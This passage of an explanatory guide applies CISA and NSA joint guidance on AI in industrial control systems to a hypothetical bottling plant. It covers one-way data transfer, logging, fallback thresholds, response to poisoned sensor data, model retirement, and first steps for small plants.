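The fourth principle of the joint guidance covers oversight and failsafe practices, on the premise that people remain responsible for physical safety whatever tools they use. CISA asks operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, log inputs and outputs, define a known good state, and involve people in important decisions.

CISA prefers architectures in which the control network pushes data outward and the AI system has no permanent inbound access. Where data must reach the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfer through audited staging buffers, intermediate stores whose contents staff can inspect. A data diode enforces the one-way flow in hardware, so an intruder in the business network cannot use the model's connection to reach a controller.

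This suits the pump clusters and the synthetic data generator, which run on exported data and send nothing back to the machines. The tank model is harder to place because its alarm has to reach the operator's screen. The plant can run the finished model inside the supervisory system and retrain it outside. Then only new releases have to enter the system, a few times a year. If they arrive on a USB stick, the 2026 guide's advice on removable media applies, including checking the cryptographic signature before use.

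One-way transfer from the plant to the model protects the plant from an attack through the model's connection, but it does not stop false readings from reaching the model.

CISA suggests passing a passive model's recommendations through a plant's existing process for approving changes. At the bottling plant, the planner would approve every reduction in inspections. CISA advises more caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. None of the bottling plant's three models needs to control equipment directly.

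### Monitoring and fallback

The tank model makes one decision a minute. Storing the time, the two inputs, the two rebuilt values, the score and the model version takes perhaps 50 bytes per decision, or about 26 megabytes a year. With this log, an engineer can run old inputs through another version and see when the results began to differ. CISA also recommends giving the AI a separate identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine.

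In CISA's example of predictive maintenance, statistical process control is used to detect unusual values in the model's own output. The plant could apply this to the weekly number of tank alarms and the average score. It should investigate unusually low values as well as high ones. Once a month, the engineer could feed the stored jammed-valve reading to the model in a test mode and check that the alarm appears on the operator's screen. This takes a few minutes and would reveal a disconnected alarm, a raised threshold or the wrong model version.

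CISA tells operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional systems. For the tank, the plant could switch to fixed level limits and manual checks if the monthly test fails, an input goes missing, or false alarms exceed the alarm budget for two weeks. The float switch stays in use throughout. For any maintenance model that sets inspection dates, the fallback is to inspect every pump quarterly, which requires more visits but no model.

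A fallback works only if people remember how to use it. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode manual skills, so operators should run the tank without the model for one shift every few months.

### Responding to an incident

If the portable meter shows 0.40 and nobody can find a fault in the plant's own meter, the shift supervisor should first stop all learning so that the false data spread no further. The supervisor should then save the current model, the quarantined readings and the logs before anyone restarts a computer. After that, the supervisor switches the tank to its fallback.

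Whether to stop production depends on what the intruder may control. CISA says that shutting down can prevent physical harm when a safety network is compromised, but that the owner may choose to keep operating when the compromised device is a workstation disconnected from the process. The bottling plant could keep filling if someone had altered only the historian, but it should stop filling the tank if nobody can trust the level reading that the controller uses.

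CISA advises deciding in advance who may disconnect systems, reviewing the response plan at least quarterly and testing it at least once a year. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* also includes an isolation plan. A plant that already holds emergency drills can use one of them to practice losing a model.

To choose a version to restore, the engineer has to find the first false reading. Bottle counts help, because the volume in the filled bottles should match the flow out of the tank. If they stopped matching in January, the February and March versions are no safer than the latest one, and the plant should restore the December model. The plant therefore needs to keep old versions for a long time, since the slowest successful attack in the 2021 experiments by Kravchik and colleagues would have taken more than three years with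 monthly retraining.

Restoring the model does not undo its earlier decisions. The engineer should run the logged readings through the restored version and look for missed alarms. If false data also reached the generator, the supplier needs to know which synthetic records to discard.

### Retiring a model

A retired model's accounts, data feed and remote connection can stay open for years if nobody closes them. The data engineer should also check who still uses the model's output, because a planner may be working from a spreadsheet that the model once filled in.

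NSA recommends that a plant securely delete AI data from a drive before reusing or discarding it, for example by overwriting the drive or destroying the key that decrypts it. The trained model also needs secure deletion, since it may retain traces of past production. The purchase contract should require the supplier to delete its copies too. If an investigation or warranty claim is possible, the plant can keep one encrypted copy offline and set a date for destroying it.

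### Which measures have experimental support

Some parts of the release rule are better supported than others. Kloft and Laskov proved that suspending updates limits an attacker, but only for a detector with a single centre, so applying their result to an autoencoder is a judgement. The limit on how far a trusted score can fall follows from simple arithmetic and holds for any model scored this way. No experiment supports the choice of 30 days, 0.02 and 0.05.

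The contamination tests by Ozbek and colleagues are good evidence that a plant should control what enters its training data, though they did not include such controls. Guarding a trusted set of data is a sensible precaution, but the validation data stayed clean in these tests, so they do not show how much protection a plant loses when an attacker reaches the trusted set too. Small simulated tests by Erba and Tippenhauer give some support for using independent sensors.

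The case for supplier terms, restricted access, one-way transfer, approval by a second person and incident plans rests on engineering judgement. The agencies give no measurements of how much these measures reduce attacks on models. Many have long been used in control networks and also guard against ordinary mistakes, so a plant has good reason to adopt the cheap ones without waiting for experiments.

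### What a small plant should do first

A plant without a data engineer cannot do all of this at once, and the joint guidance does not rank its advice for small operators. The order below puts measures against physical harm first, then measures that take hours before those that take weeks.

1. Make sure that no dangerous outcome depends on a model alone. For the tank, this means fitting the float switch.
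2. Turn off automatic retraining, and save the current model, its threshold and its training data on a drive that stays offline. This takes an afternoon.
3. Remove write access to the historian from everyone who does not need it, and close supplier connections that are permanently open.
4. Write one page that names who may switch each model off and what staff do instead.
5. Add the supplier terms when the next contract comes up for renewal.

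A second instrument is a higher priority than signed ledgers and data diodes. It costs less, and they offer little protection against a contractor or shift leader who supplies false readings at the source.

With retraining turned off, the model slowly goes out of date, but the bottling plant could tolerate this. If a clogging filter lowers the flow by 0.01 a month, the unchanged tank model starts raising alarms in the ninth month. Those alarms are correct, because the filter needs cleaning. If the plant retrained the model by hand after six months, the rebuilt flow would have moved by about 0.06, so the release rule would reject the update and a technician would check the tank sooner.
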